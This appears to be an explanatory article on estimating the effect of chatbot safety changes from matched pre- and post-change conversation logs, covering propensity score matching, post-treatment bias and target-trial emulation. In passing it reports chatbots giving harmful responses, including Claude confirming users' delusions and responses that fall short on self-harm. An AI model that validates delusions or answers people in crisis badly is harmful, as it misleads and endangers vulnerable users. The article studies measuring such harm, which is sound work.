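# Estimating the effect of a chatbot safety change from matched historical logs

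## The safety change, the logs and the missing control group

A safety change is a change that a developer makes to a chatbot to reduce harm. It may affect the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins), a filter, the routing of conversations between models, or the interface. The effect of the change is the difference between the harm that occurred with it and the harm that would have occurred without it. A developer can estimate the harm without the change by leaving some users on the old system as a control group. When everyone moves to the new system at once, there is no control group. One alternative is to use logs of conversations from before the change. An analyst matches each new conversation with a similar old one, then compares how often harm occurred in the two sets.

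OpenAI's update to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 is a useful case. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the new version of the default model gave responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often in conversations touching on mental health. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15, 2025. The replacement went live on October 3, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The figures differ by domain ("production traffic" means live conversations with real users):

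| Domain | Fall in undesired responses, production traffic | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Compliant responses on a hard test set, August → October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 97% |

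The falls measured in production traffic are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A drop of 65% could mean that undesired responses went from 20 in every 100 sensitive exchanges to 7, or from 2 to 0.7. The conversations are also very rare, with about 100 in every million messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that with so few cases, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

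The post doesn't describe any matching or control group, or explain how OpenAI calculated the August rate. If the company compared October's traffic directly with August's, the figure also reflects whatever else changed between the two dates. Along with the new model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which would change the mix of conversations each model handled. People may also have brought different problems to ChatGPT in October than in August.

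The test sets in the last column avoid this difficulty because OpenAI ran the same evaluations on both versions. But OpenAI built those evaluations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic. The results are good evidence that the October model behaves better on hard cases, but much weaker evidence about how far harm fell among ChatGPT users. For a further safety change in May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results from internal evaluations only, including a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

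### Logs, graders and harm rates

A deployment log is the record that a chatbot service keeps of its conversations. Outsiders rarely see one, but for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) obtained something close to one by paying 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export and donate their full histories, 202,590 conversations in all. Each conversation is a single session of messages. Every message has its text, some metadata and a label for the sender (the user, the assistant or a software tool), and the export also shows which model version served the conversation. Participants reported their age and gender separately from the export.

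A log also doesn't record whether the user came to harm afterwards. It contains the text of the responses, and a person or a model has to label each one as harmful or not. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the grader so that no model from ChatGPT's developer would mark the answers. For each health-related answer, the grader received the last five exchanges as context. It scored the answer from 1 to 7 on the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the adequacy of the safeguards, and then gave an overall safety score, on which lower numbers mean greater risk. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst answer and counted anything at 3 or below as high-risk.

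A harm rate is then the number of units with a recorded harm divided by the total number of units. The choice of unit can change the rate considerably. Of the 15,555 health conversations in the donated histories, between 20.6% and 26.3% were high-risk, depending on the country, but the share of users with at least one high-risk conversation ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. Scoring a conversation by its worst answer also gives longer conversations more chances to count as harmful, so a safety change that only shortened conversations could lower the rate without improving any response.

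Grades also depend on what the grader knows about the user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella regraded 5,657 of the conversations, this time giving the grader a profile of each user drawn from that person's earlier chats. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, although the responses were unchanged. Any comparison of logs from before and after the safety change therefore needs to use the same unit, definition of harm and grader for both periods.

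### What random assignment would provide

Suppose someone in distress wrote to ChatGPT on October 10, 2025. The outcome under the new model, Y(1), is 1 if the conversation contained a harmful response and 0 if it did not. Y(0), coded the same way, is the outcome the conversation would have had if OpenAI had left the old model in place. The effect of the safety change on this conversation is the difference between these two potential outcomes, Y(1) − Y(0). It is −1 if the change prevented a harm, 0 if it made no difference, and +1 if it caused one.

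The log contains only Y(1). In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Causal Inference* (2025) treats it as a missing data problem, since at least one of the two outcomes is missing for every unit. Rerunning the old model on the user's opening message would recover its first reply but not the rest of the conversation, because what a person writes next depends on the answer they got.

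Researchers get around the problem by estimating an average effect instead of the effect on a single conversation. The average effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over all the conversations of interest. The two means can come from different groups, provided that the groups are alike in everything that bears on harm. The most reliable way to make them alike is to have the developer's software assign each user to the old or new system at random. The assignment then doesn't depend on the user's age, mood or reasons for writing, so each group gets about the same proportion of teenagers and of people in crisis. *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) explains that because randomisation balances both observed and unobserved characteristics, the difference between the two groups' averages is enough to estimate the effect. If 4% of conversations on the old system contain a recorded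 harm and 3% on the new one do, the estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point. Some imbalance will remain by chance, but it shrinks as the groups grow, and the usual margins of error allow for it.

A randomised rollout also provides a concurrent control, a comparison group that the developer observes over the same period as the treated group. Both groups experience the same news and school holidays, and if the developer revises its grader halfway through, the revision applies to both.

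*MATRI* (2026) reports a trial of this kind, which randomly assigned 14,961 users of a maternal health assistant to one version and 15,038 to another, and followed each user for 14 days. The analysis excluded the earlier part of the rollout, when the procedure for assigning users was still changing. It kept users who never sent a substantive message, which is sensible because dropping them could have undone the balance created by random assignment. The analysis measured engagement, but the same design would also work for measuring harm.

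### Why a developer may not randomise

The obvious objection to a randomised rollout is that it leaves some people without a protection that the developer already believes works. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a figure of over 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 0.15% of them have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated, that is more than a million people a week, and a control group of just 1% of users would leave about 10,000 of them on the old model. The objection is stronger the surer the developer is that the change helps. Compliance on a hard test set rose from 27% to 92%, so withholding the new model looks difficult to defend. But some safety changes could plausibly make things worse. For instance, a strict filter might drive people in crisis out of the conversation altogether. In such cases, a trial also protects users.

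If a statute, a regulator's order or a court settlement requires a safeguard for every user from a given date, the developer cannot legally keep even a small control group without it. Even without such a rule, a company may not want a list of users it knowingly left on the less safe version. More generally, *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) says that a deployment might not be randomised because a partner organisation considers randomisation inappropriate or undesirable.

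A safety change can also be made to a part of the system that all users share, such as the router that sends sensitive conversations to a particular model. Running a second router for a control group takes engineering work. This seems a weaker reason than the others, since it is mostly a matter of effort, and the maternal health team ran two versions side by side. The difficulty is more serious when a component carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's May 2026 update introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the model can use in later conversations with the same person. A developer who randomised by conversation would have to keep the new system's notes out of conversations assigned to the old one. Randomising by user avoids this problem.

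Writing only Y(1) and Y(0) for each user assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on which system somebody else has. Without that assumption, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) sets out, each of N users has 2^N potential outcomes instead of two, which is more than a million for just 20 users. In a randomised trial, a teenager whom the new system refuses can ask a friend who still has the old one. The harmful response then appears in the control group's logs, and the gap between the groups overstates what the change would do if everyone had it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), on trials that randomise access to AI, lists such spillovers among the threats to a valid result, along with contamination of the control group and model updates during the study. It recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the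 way people influence one another, which might mean assigning whole schools rather than individual pupils. This helps when the developer knows who is in contact with whom, but developers of public chatbots mostly lack that information.

One recent change, which OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, leaves no adult control group. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, and it will not reconstruct how an attack happened, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026). These limits "apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", OpenAI wrote. New limits on practical information about weapons cover only teenagers. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence. OpenAI said the safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks, and it promised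 a public report in early 2027 on, among other things, how effective its safeguards are. The report will cover July to December 2026, a period that includes the change. OpenAI has not listed the metrics it will publish, as Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

### Old conversations as a control group

Without a control group, the pre-change logs are the natural comparison. The crudest method subtracts the harm rate before the change from the rate after it. A somewhat better one, the interrupted time series, projects the earlier trend forward and compares the later rates with the projection. In matching, the analyst pools the two sets of logs and estimates each conversation's propensity score, which is the probability, given its measured characteristics, that it comes from the post-change period. The analyst then pairs each post-change conversation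 with a pre-change one that has a similar score, using each pre-change conversation at most once. The estimated effect is the difference in harm rates between the paired sets.

In medical terms, the old conversations are a historical control, which is a type of external control, a comparison group from outside the study. According to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), regulators accept trials that depend on external controls mainly in rare, severe or paediatric conditions where randomisation is infeasible. A chatbot developer has an advantage over a medical researcher in having an enormous supply of old records. This makes close matches easier to find, but it doesn't correct for differences between the two periods that the logs do not capture.

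No published study appears to have used exactly this design to evaluate a chatbot safety change, but some have used parts of it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) used one-to-one propensity matching without replacement on customer-service chats at Alibaba, pairing 11,069 chats that an AI agent handled under human supervision with the same number that human workers handled alone. It compared kinds of service rather than periods before and after a safety change. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used propensity scores to compare people who use AI companions with other social media users. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined the periods before and after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but it used posts in an online community rather than conversations with the chatbot.

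The closest study is again Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's, which compared harm rates across successive versions of ChatGPT. Among 14,420 health conversations that each used a single model throughout, the high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, including from 10.9% to 28.9% in India and from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil. The models ranked in the same order after adjustment for country and topic, and also within users who had moved from one model to the next. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella concede that they cannot fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period when it was in use. Between early 2023, when people were using GPT-3.5, and late 2025, when they were using GPT-5.1, people may also have grown used to bringing ChatGPT more serious complaints.

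## Which effect is being estimated

### The effect on the treated

Let D equal 1 for a conversation in the post-change logs and 0 for one in the pre-change logs. Y(1) and Y(0) are still the outcomes that a conversation would have had with and without the safety change. Matching new conversations to old ones is a way of estimating the effect on the treated,

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1],

where the bar restricts the average to conversations with D = 1. In words, this is the average difference that the change made to the conversations that took place under it. The logs already contain Y(1) for all of those conversations, so the analyst only has to estimate how often the old system would have responded harmfully in them.

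The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the average over both groups together, as *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) explains. It can differ from the effect on the treated when the change helps some conversations more than others. Suppose the change prevents 10 harmful responses in every 1,000 crisis conversations and has no effect on other conversations, and that crisis conversations make up 2% of the old logs and 4% of the new. The effect on the treated is then 0.4 fewer harmful responses per 1,000 conversations. If the old and new logs are the same size, the average treatment effect is 0.3 fewer per 1,000.

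Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, recommend estimating the effect on the treated when the treated group is representative of everyone ever likely to receive the treatment, and the average effect when the decision is whether to give it to everyone. When a change already applies to everyone, all current conversations are treated, so the effect on the treated is also the effect on all current users. The average effect would also include an estimate of how the new system would have handled conversations from before the change, which a developer rarely needs. If the developer had changed the system only for teenagers, the effect on the treated would be a poor guide to the change's effect on adults.

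*Propensity-score matching analysis in COVID-19-related studies* (2024) reports that researchers often confuse the two effects. It adds that an analyst who drops treated units that lack a good match estimates neither, only the effect in the remaining matched sample. In chatbot logs, the unmatched conversations may be of a kind that was rare before the change, and the developer may care about those most.

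The plain before-and-after difference is something else again. Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | D = 1] splits it into two parts:

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]).

The part in brackets is the difference there would have been between the two periods without the safety change. Suppose the harm rate fell from 4% to 3%, but the old system's rate would have risen to 5% in the later period because more people were writing in distress. The effect on the treated is then a fall of two percentage points, while the plain difference is a fall of only one. If the old system's rate would have fallen to 3% anyway, the effect is zero.

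A change that coincides with a model release may have another cause. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025, around the release of two new models. They do not attribute the rise to either model, because the mix of people who submit feedback and users' trust in AI may also have changed.

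Adjusting for measured characteristics may shrink the bracketed part without removing it. Young and Dillon could test this unusually well because Microsoft had switched on a Windows feature for a random set of devices while other users could opt in. Their best estimates from the opt-in group showed a 54% fall in the targeted outcome, compared with 43% in the experiment.

### Several quantities called the harm rate

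A self-harm safeguard could change how often people send risky messages, how often the chatbot answers them badly, or both. An invented example shows how far the resulting rates can diverge:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky messages per 100,000 messages | 50 | 80 | +60% |
| Share of risky messages answered badly | 10% | 3.5% | −65% |
| Bad answers per 100,000 messages | 5 | 2.8 | −44% |

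The model's responses to risky messages have improved by 65%, but the number of bad answers has fallen by only 44%. If risky messages had risen to 143 per 100,000, the number of bad answers would not have fallen at all. OpenAI's 65% for self-harm seems to be the same kind of figure as the one in the middle row. If so, it is compatible with many different falls in the number of bad answers.

The percentage that measures the safeguard's effect depends on why risky messages increased. If the cause was unrelated to the safeguard, such as a distressing news story, the old system would also have received 80 risky messages and answered 8 badly. The effect on the treated is then a fall from 8 to 2.8, which is again 65%. If people wrote more openly because the new system responded better, the old system would have received only 50, and the effect is the 44% fall. The logs look identical in both cases,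 so a developer should publish all three rows.

A rate per message can also move differently from a rate per user. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) distinguishes the two. The rate per message is the total number of bad answers divided by the total number of risky messages, while the rate per user is the average of each user's own share of bad answers. Suppose a heavy user sends 100 risky messages, a light user sends 10, and both get bad answers 10% of the time. After the change, the heavy user's share falls to 5% and the light user's rises to 30%. The rate per message falls from 10% to 7.3%, but the rate per user rises from 10% to 17.5%. The search company Yandex has reported such discrepancies in real experiments. They are likely to matter for chatbots if use is as uneven as on other online platforms, where a few "power users" generate most of the activity, according to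 *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024).

The length of the exchange also matters. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk of suicide or self-harm, up from 97.2% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In multi-turn test scenarios, the figure was 86%, up from 56%. The share of inappropriate responses halved on single messages and fell by about two-thirds in longer exchanges. The two results are not interchangeable, though length may not explain all of the difference because the scenarios also varied in severity.

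A safety change can also change the denominator of such a rate. If the new system asks more follow-up questions, a conversation with one bad answer might grow from five answers to ten. The rate per answer then halves, although the user has received the same bad answer. Jin and Ba (2021), in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*, discuss the "stable denominator assumption", which holds when the treatment does not change the denominator. They advise testing this assumption separately and, if it fails, studying the numerator and denominator one at a time. The test is simple in a randomised experiment but harder with logs from two periods, because the denominator may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the safety change.

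### Conditioning on consequences of the change

The safety change can influence how long a conversation lasts, and selecting on anything it influences makes the two groups different. This is a problem for an analyst who compares only long conversations because many safeguards fail in them, or who matches each long conversation with another of similar length.

Suppose 1,000 people in distress write to a chatbot, 800 of them moderately distressed and 200 severely. Under the old system, every conversation runs past ten turns, and the chatbot gives a harmful response in 5% of the moderate cases and 30% of the severe ones, or 100 conversations in all. Under the new system, 700 of the moderately distressed people soon leave to call a friend or a helpline, and none of them receives a harmful response. The other 300 conversations still run past ten turns, with harmful responses in 4% of the moderate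 cases and 24% of the severe ones, or 52 conversations in all. The harm rate has fallen in both groups, and the number of harmful conversations has nearly halved. Yet among conversations longer than ten turns, the harm rate has risen from 10% to 17%, because two-thirds of them now involve severe distress.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the same mechanism with a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. If the class works, the pupils who still have little interest in politics afterwards are the ones who were hardest to interest in it. Comparing them with uninterested pupils who never took the class could make it look as if the class had reduced voting. The bias can be of any size and in either direction, and a larger sample does not remove it. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political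 science journals, 35 made the mistake of conditioning on a post-treatment variable.

Selecting on later turns or on whether the user returns has the same problem, and it also leaves some outcomes undefined. The fifth answer in a conversation cannot be harmful or harmless if the user left after the third. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) addresses this problem in a study that sent election officials questions from people with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the questions from Latino names and 70.5% of the others. Among the replies alone, those to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, a gap within the margin of error. When Coppock counted missing replies as unfriendly, so that every official had an outcome, the gap grew to 6 points and fell outside the margin of error. He also tried to bound the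 effect among officials who would have replied to either name, but the bounds ran from −66 to +65 points, which gives almost no information.

For chatbot logs, the best of these remedies seems to be counting a response that was never given as not harmful. Every conversation then has an outcome, and the method suits the practical question of how many harmful responses the system produced. However, it also counts a user who leaves for a less safe chatbot as a success.

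The denominator should be something the new system could not yet have influenced. The number of risky messages is unsuitable after the first turn, because what people write depends on the answers they get. The number of conversations is also unsuitable if the change affects how often people come back. Two better choices are the users active when the change took effect, and each user's first conversation after the change that opens with a risky message. Later conversations are a particular problem for a safeguard like OpenAI's safety summaries, because the system may already have notes on the person.

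The characteristics used for matching should also come from before the change. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that this creates a dilemma for survey researchers, because asking people about themselves beforehand may change how they respond later. Reading a user's earlier messages does not carry that risk.

### Harmful responses and harm to people

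A safety change may reduce harmful responses without reducing the number of people harmed, which logs rarely show. Sharma and colleagues distinguished between harmful responses and actual harm in their analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. They also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

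Sharma and colleagues regard these last two figures as probable lower bounds, because people may not realise what has happened, or may never return to the chatbot to say so. In a before-and-after comparison, a safeguard that made people less likely to return would therefore reduce recorded regret even if it helped nobody. User ratings are no better as a substitute, since among conversations submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

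Some harms do not appear in any single response that a grader could flag. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a commentary on chatbots and mental health, describes disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, which can occur "even when nothing overtly “unsafe” is written", and notes that some users drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks. Other harms are severe enough to be reported in the press, including deaths and hospital admissions. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three cases of suicide or attempted suicide in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. The review urges caution because its evidence comes from media accounts. Such cases are too few and too unevenly reported to serve as the outcome of a matched comparison.

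The estimate measures the effect on harmful responses. Inferring how much harm was avoided requires the further assumption that fewer harmful responses lead to less harm. That assumption is easier to accept for a model that stops giving out methods of self-harm than for one that discourages emotional reliance, because the harm from reliance builds up slowly.

### The trial one would have run

A good way to keep these choices consistent is to write down the randomised trial that the developer would have run, and then imitate it with the logs. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, proposed this for medical research and called the imagined experiment the target trial. Its protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how to assign them, how long to follow people, which outcome to record, which effect to estimate and how to analyse the data.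 A reporting checklist by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, puts each part of the trial beside its imitation. The table does this for a self-harm safeguard, borrowing the dates of OpenAI's October 2025 update:

| Element | Randomised trial | Imitation with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with at least 14 days of earlier use who open a conversation with a message suggesting suicidal thoughts | The same rule in both periods, with one fixed classifier reading the opening messages |
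| Versions compared | The old system, or the new one with everything shipped alongside it | The system in force from August 29 to September 25, and from October 3 to October 30 |
| Assignment | At random, by user | By date, then matching on characteristics from the 14 days before each window |
| Time zero | The opening message of the user's first eligible conversation | The same, within each window |
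| Follow-up | Seven days | The same |
| Outcome | At least one harmful response about self-harm | The same, with one grader who sees neither dates nor model names |
| Effect | The effect of being moved to the new system | The effect on the treated |
| Analysis | Difference and ratio of the two harm rates | The same, between the matched sets |

Time zero is the moment when a person becomes eligible, receives a treatment and starts to count towards the results. A trial lines these up automatically, but an analyst working from records has to choose the dates, and often chooses badly. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned dates. For one ovarian cancer treatment, an analysis with misaligned dates put the hazard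 ratio (the relative rate of the outcome at any given time) at 0.56, suggesting a large benefit. With the dates aligned, it was 1.12, which was compatible with the result of an actual trial.

In the chatbot case, the later window has to start on the day of the change. If it started three weeks later, the people the new system served worst might already have left. Studies of hormone therapy are the classic example of this problem. An observational study found a lower risk of heart disease among women already taking the therapy than among women who were not, but women who had suffered early ill effects were less likely to still be taking it. Researchers then reanalysed the same data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who were not, and found a higher risk, as a randomised trial had.

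The earlier window closes on September 25 so that its seven days of follow-up end before the new system arrives. A conversation from September 30 would have most of its follow-up under the new system. The matching uses characteristics measured before each window opens, because by mid-October a user's recent history already includes answers from the new model. A user who chose a different model after October 3 stays in the new group because the effect defined in the table is that of the move itself, as in a trial that analyses people by the version assigned to them.

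Eligibility must not depend on anything the safeguard produces. Anthropic's safeguards include a classifier that detects signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with crisis resources. An analyst evaluating its launch could not select conversations in which the banner appeared, because the old logs would contain none. The analyst can instead select conversations by running the classifier on the opening messages from both periods.

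Restricting the study to opening messages leaves out people whose distress emerges gradually, who are the people OpenAI's May 2026 update was meant to help. The study could instead include every adult who uses the chatbot in the window and count harmful responses over the following week. If 0.15% of these users show signs of suicidal planning and a tenth of those receive a bad answer, 15 in every 100,000 users are affected. A large developer has enough users for this, although the grading would be expensive. Because the outcomes are so rare, it is also worth reporting both the relative and the absolute effect, following Cashin and colleagues. In the earlier example, a 44% fall meant 2.2 fewer bad answers per 100,000 messages.

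The imitation is weakest in the assignment row, because the same eligibility rule can admit different people in different periods. Seeger, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for external control groups for single arm trials*, give the example of blinatumomab, a leukaemia drug. Researchers tested it without a control group, then compared the trial's patients with patients from outside the trial. Both groups had to be at least 18, but 28% of the trial's patients were 55 or older, against 10% of the comparison group. The researchers had to adjust for such differences, in one analysis by weighting patients on their propensity scores. About a year later, a randomised trial produced estimates quite close to theirs.

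## Matching old conversations to new ones without replacement

After fixing the two windows, the eligibility rule and the outcome, the analyst pools the eligible conversations and matches them. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* treats everything before the comparison of harm rates as study design and advises doing it without looking at the outcomes. An analyst who could see the harm rates might keep adjusting the match until the safety change looked good.

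This rule is easy to enforce with chatbot logs, because there is no outcome until a grader labels the responses. The analyst can match first and send only the matched conversations to the grader, which also saves money. Statisticians first developed matching for much the same purpose, to choose which controls from a large pool to follow up when following up all of them would cost too much.

### Choosing the characteristics

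The new system must not have influenced the characteristics used for matching, so the only usable part of a conversation is the user's opening message. An analyst can match on that message's topic, language, length and apparent level of distress. They can also use the account's age and country, and the user's record before the window opened, such as how often they wrote and how many harmful responses they received. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* reports that studies using only a few convenient variables, such as demographics, generally perform poorly, and that some good examples use 50 or even 100. Leaving out an important cause of harm can badly bias the estimate, while including an irrelevant variable usually reduces precision only slightly.

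Variables that reveal the date but have no bearing on harm are an exception. The app's version number, for example, might identify the period almost perfectly. In *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity-Score Weighted Power Priors*, a paper on combining drug trials with outside data, Polak, Labrecque and colleagues (2025) advise against including such variables because they can amplify any remaining bias. The calendar date is the extreme case, since no old conversation can match a new one on it. Matching therefore can't remove the effect of something that changed with the date alone.

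### The propensity score

For a conversation with characteristics x, the propensity score is

e(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x),

the probability that it comes from the new logs. In most studies the score concerns who receives a treatment, but Polak and colleagues make a similar adaptation to separate trial patients from outside patients. The score depends on how many logs the analyst collects. If the pool contains 300 new and 700 old conversations of some kind, their score is 0.3. With twice as many old logs, it would be about 0.18.

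Few conversations share exactly the same long list of characteristics, so the analyst estimates the score with a model. The usual choice is logistic regression,

log[e(x) / (1 − e(x))] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ,

where the left-hand side is called the logit of the score. The model's job is to produce matched sets that look alike, and its accuracy at telling old conversations from new ones is a poor guide to how well it does this. Near-perfect accuracy would in fact be bad news, since it would mean that few new conversations had an old counterpart.

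Matching on a single number works because of a result that Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved when they introduced the score. Among conversations with the same score, the characteristics have the same distribution in both periods:

X ⊥ D | e(X),

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The reason is that e(x) is already the probability that the conversation is new, so the other details of x add no information about the period.

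Suppose the pool contains 300 new and 700 old conversations in which adults ask about sleep, and 30 new and 70 old ones in which teenagers ask about diets. Both kinds have a score of 0.3, so matching on the score may pair a teenager asking about diets with an adult asking about sleep. The two sets are still balanced, because adults asking about sleep make up 91% of the new conversations with that score and 91% of the old ones.

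Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that no coarser summary of the characteristics has this property. If unconfoundedness holds given all the characteristics, it also holds given the score alone, and the average difference between pairs with equal scores is then an unbiased estimate of the effect. To estimate the effect on the treated, the analyst must match every new conversation, or a random sample of them. These results assume the true score and exact matches, but an analyst has only an estimated score and near matches. Matching on the score also does not balance characteristics that the model omits, except where they are correlated with ones it includes.

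The method also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of new conversation must also occur in the old logs, so the score e(x) must be below 1 wherever there are new conversations. If the safety change arrived on the same day as a voice mode, the new voice conversations would have no old ones to match with, and any estimate for them would be extrapolated from text conversations. Kinds of conversation that appear only in the old logs are harmless because the analyst leaves them unused.

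### Pairing the conversations

The simplest method, greedy matching, goes through the new conversations one at a time and pairs each with the closest old conversation that is still available. Optimal matching chooses all the pairs together to minimise the total distance. Suppose two new conversations have scores of 0.40 and 0.30, and two old ones have scores of 0.35 and 0.48. Greedy matching that starts with 0.40 pairs it with 0.35, so 0.30 is paired with 0.48, for a total distance of 0.23. Optimal matching pairs 0.40 with 0.48 and 0.30 with 0.35, for a total of 0.13.

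Both methods used the same two old conversations, so the difference in harm rates between the sets would be identical. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* cites research showing that this is typical: optimal matching selects mostly the same controls as greedy matching but assigns them to better pairs. Optimal matching is worth the extra computation if reviewers will read the pairs side by side, but less so if only the averages matter.

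A caliper is the largest allowed difference between the scores in a pair. A narrow caliper prevents bad matches but leaves more new conversations unmatched. Austin (2010), in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching*, tried 50 widths on simulated data sets of 10,000 people, about a quarter of them treated. He recommends matching on the logit of the score with a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of that logit, which removed at least 98% of the bias in the unadjusted comparison when at least some characteristics were continuous. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* repeats this advice, which is still the usual one. But the outcome in Austin's simulations would have affected about 29% of untreated people. Harmful responses are often thousands of times rarer, so a small error in matching the riskiest conversations matters much more.

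With a caliper, the order of greedy matching also affects which conversations get matched. If the limit in the example above were 0.10, starting with 0.40 would leave 0.30 unmatched, while starting with 0.30 would match both. Many programs choose the order at random. To show how much the estimate can vary, *Greedy caliper propensity score matching can yield variable estimates* repeated the matching 1,000 times in each of 36 simulated data sets, changing only the order. In a later comparison of matching algorithms, Austin found that the order had at most a modest effect on estimates. These findings are compatible, because a method can do equally well on average under any order and still give different estimates for a single data set, which is all a developer evaluating a safety change has. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* warns that analysts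 could try several random seeds and report the result they like. Fixing the order before grading begins prevents this.

### Checking balance and taking the difference

After matching, the analyst checks whether the two sets have similar characteristics. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, the difference between the two sets' means for a characteristic divided by its standard deviation. If a characteristic remains unbalanced, the analyst can add its square or its interaction with another variable to the score model and match again. Rematching is legitimate as long as nobody has looked at the outcomes.

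Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Randomization-Based Inference for Average Treatment Effects in Inexactly Matched Observational Studies* (2023) that researchers routinely accept a match when every standardised difference is below a threshold such as 0.2, and then analyse the pairs as if they came from a randomised experiment. The remaining differences within pairs can still bias the result. The paper's remedy is to reweight each pair using the two scores, which estimates the average effect over everyone in the matched sample, not the effect on the treated.

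Once the match is final, the grader labels both sets and the analyst averages the paired differences,

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Yₘ₍ᵢ₎),

where n is the number of pairs and m(i) is the old conversation paired with new conversation i. Because every pair counts equally, this equals the difference in harm rates between the matched sets.

### Matched chats at Alibaba

The Alibaba study mentioned earlier, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, applies this procedure to real chats. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned some customer-service workers to supervise the AI agent while others, the control group, handled every chat themselves. Random assignment could not directly show how well human intervention worked after different kinds of AI failure, so the researchers used matching. They drew the matches from chats that control-group workers handled during the same few weeks, which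 avoids the main weakness of old chatbot logs.

The researchers estimated the propensity score by logistic regression and used nearest-neighbour matching with calipers. The characteristics they matched on included the customer's history, the type of problem and each worker's record over the two weeks before the experiment. They also used a language model's ratings of the sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message. An analyst could rate the opening message to a chatbot in the same way, provided that the same model rates the messages from both periods.

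The researchers matched 11,069 of the 11,507 treated chats, each to a different chat from a pool of 15,962 potential controls. The 438 treated chats without an acceptable match were disproportionately ones that software had passed to a human because the problem was beyond the AI. Matching excluded 5.8% of those chats, but only about 2% of each other kind.

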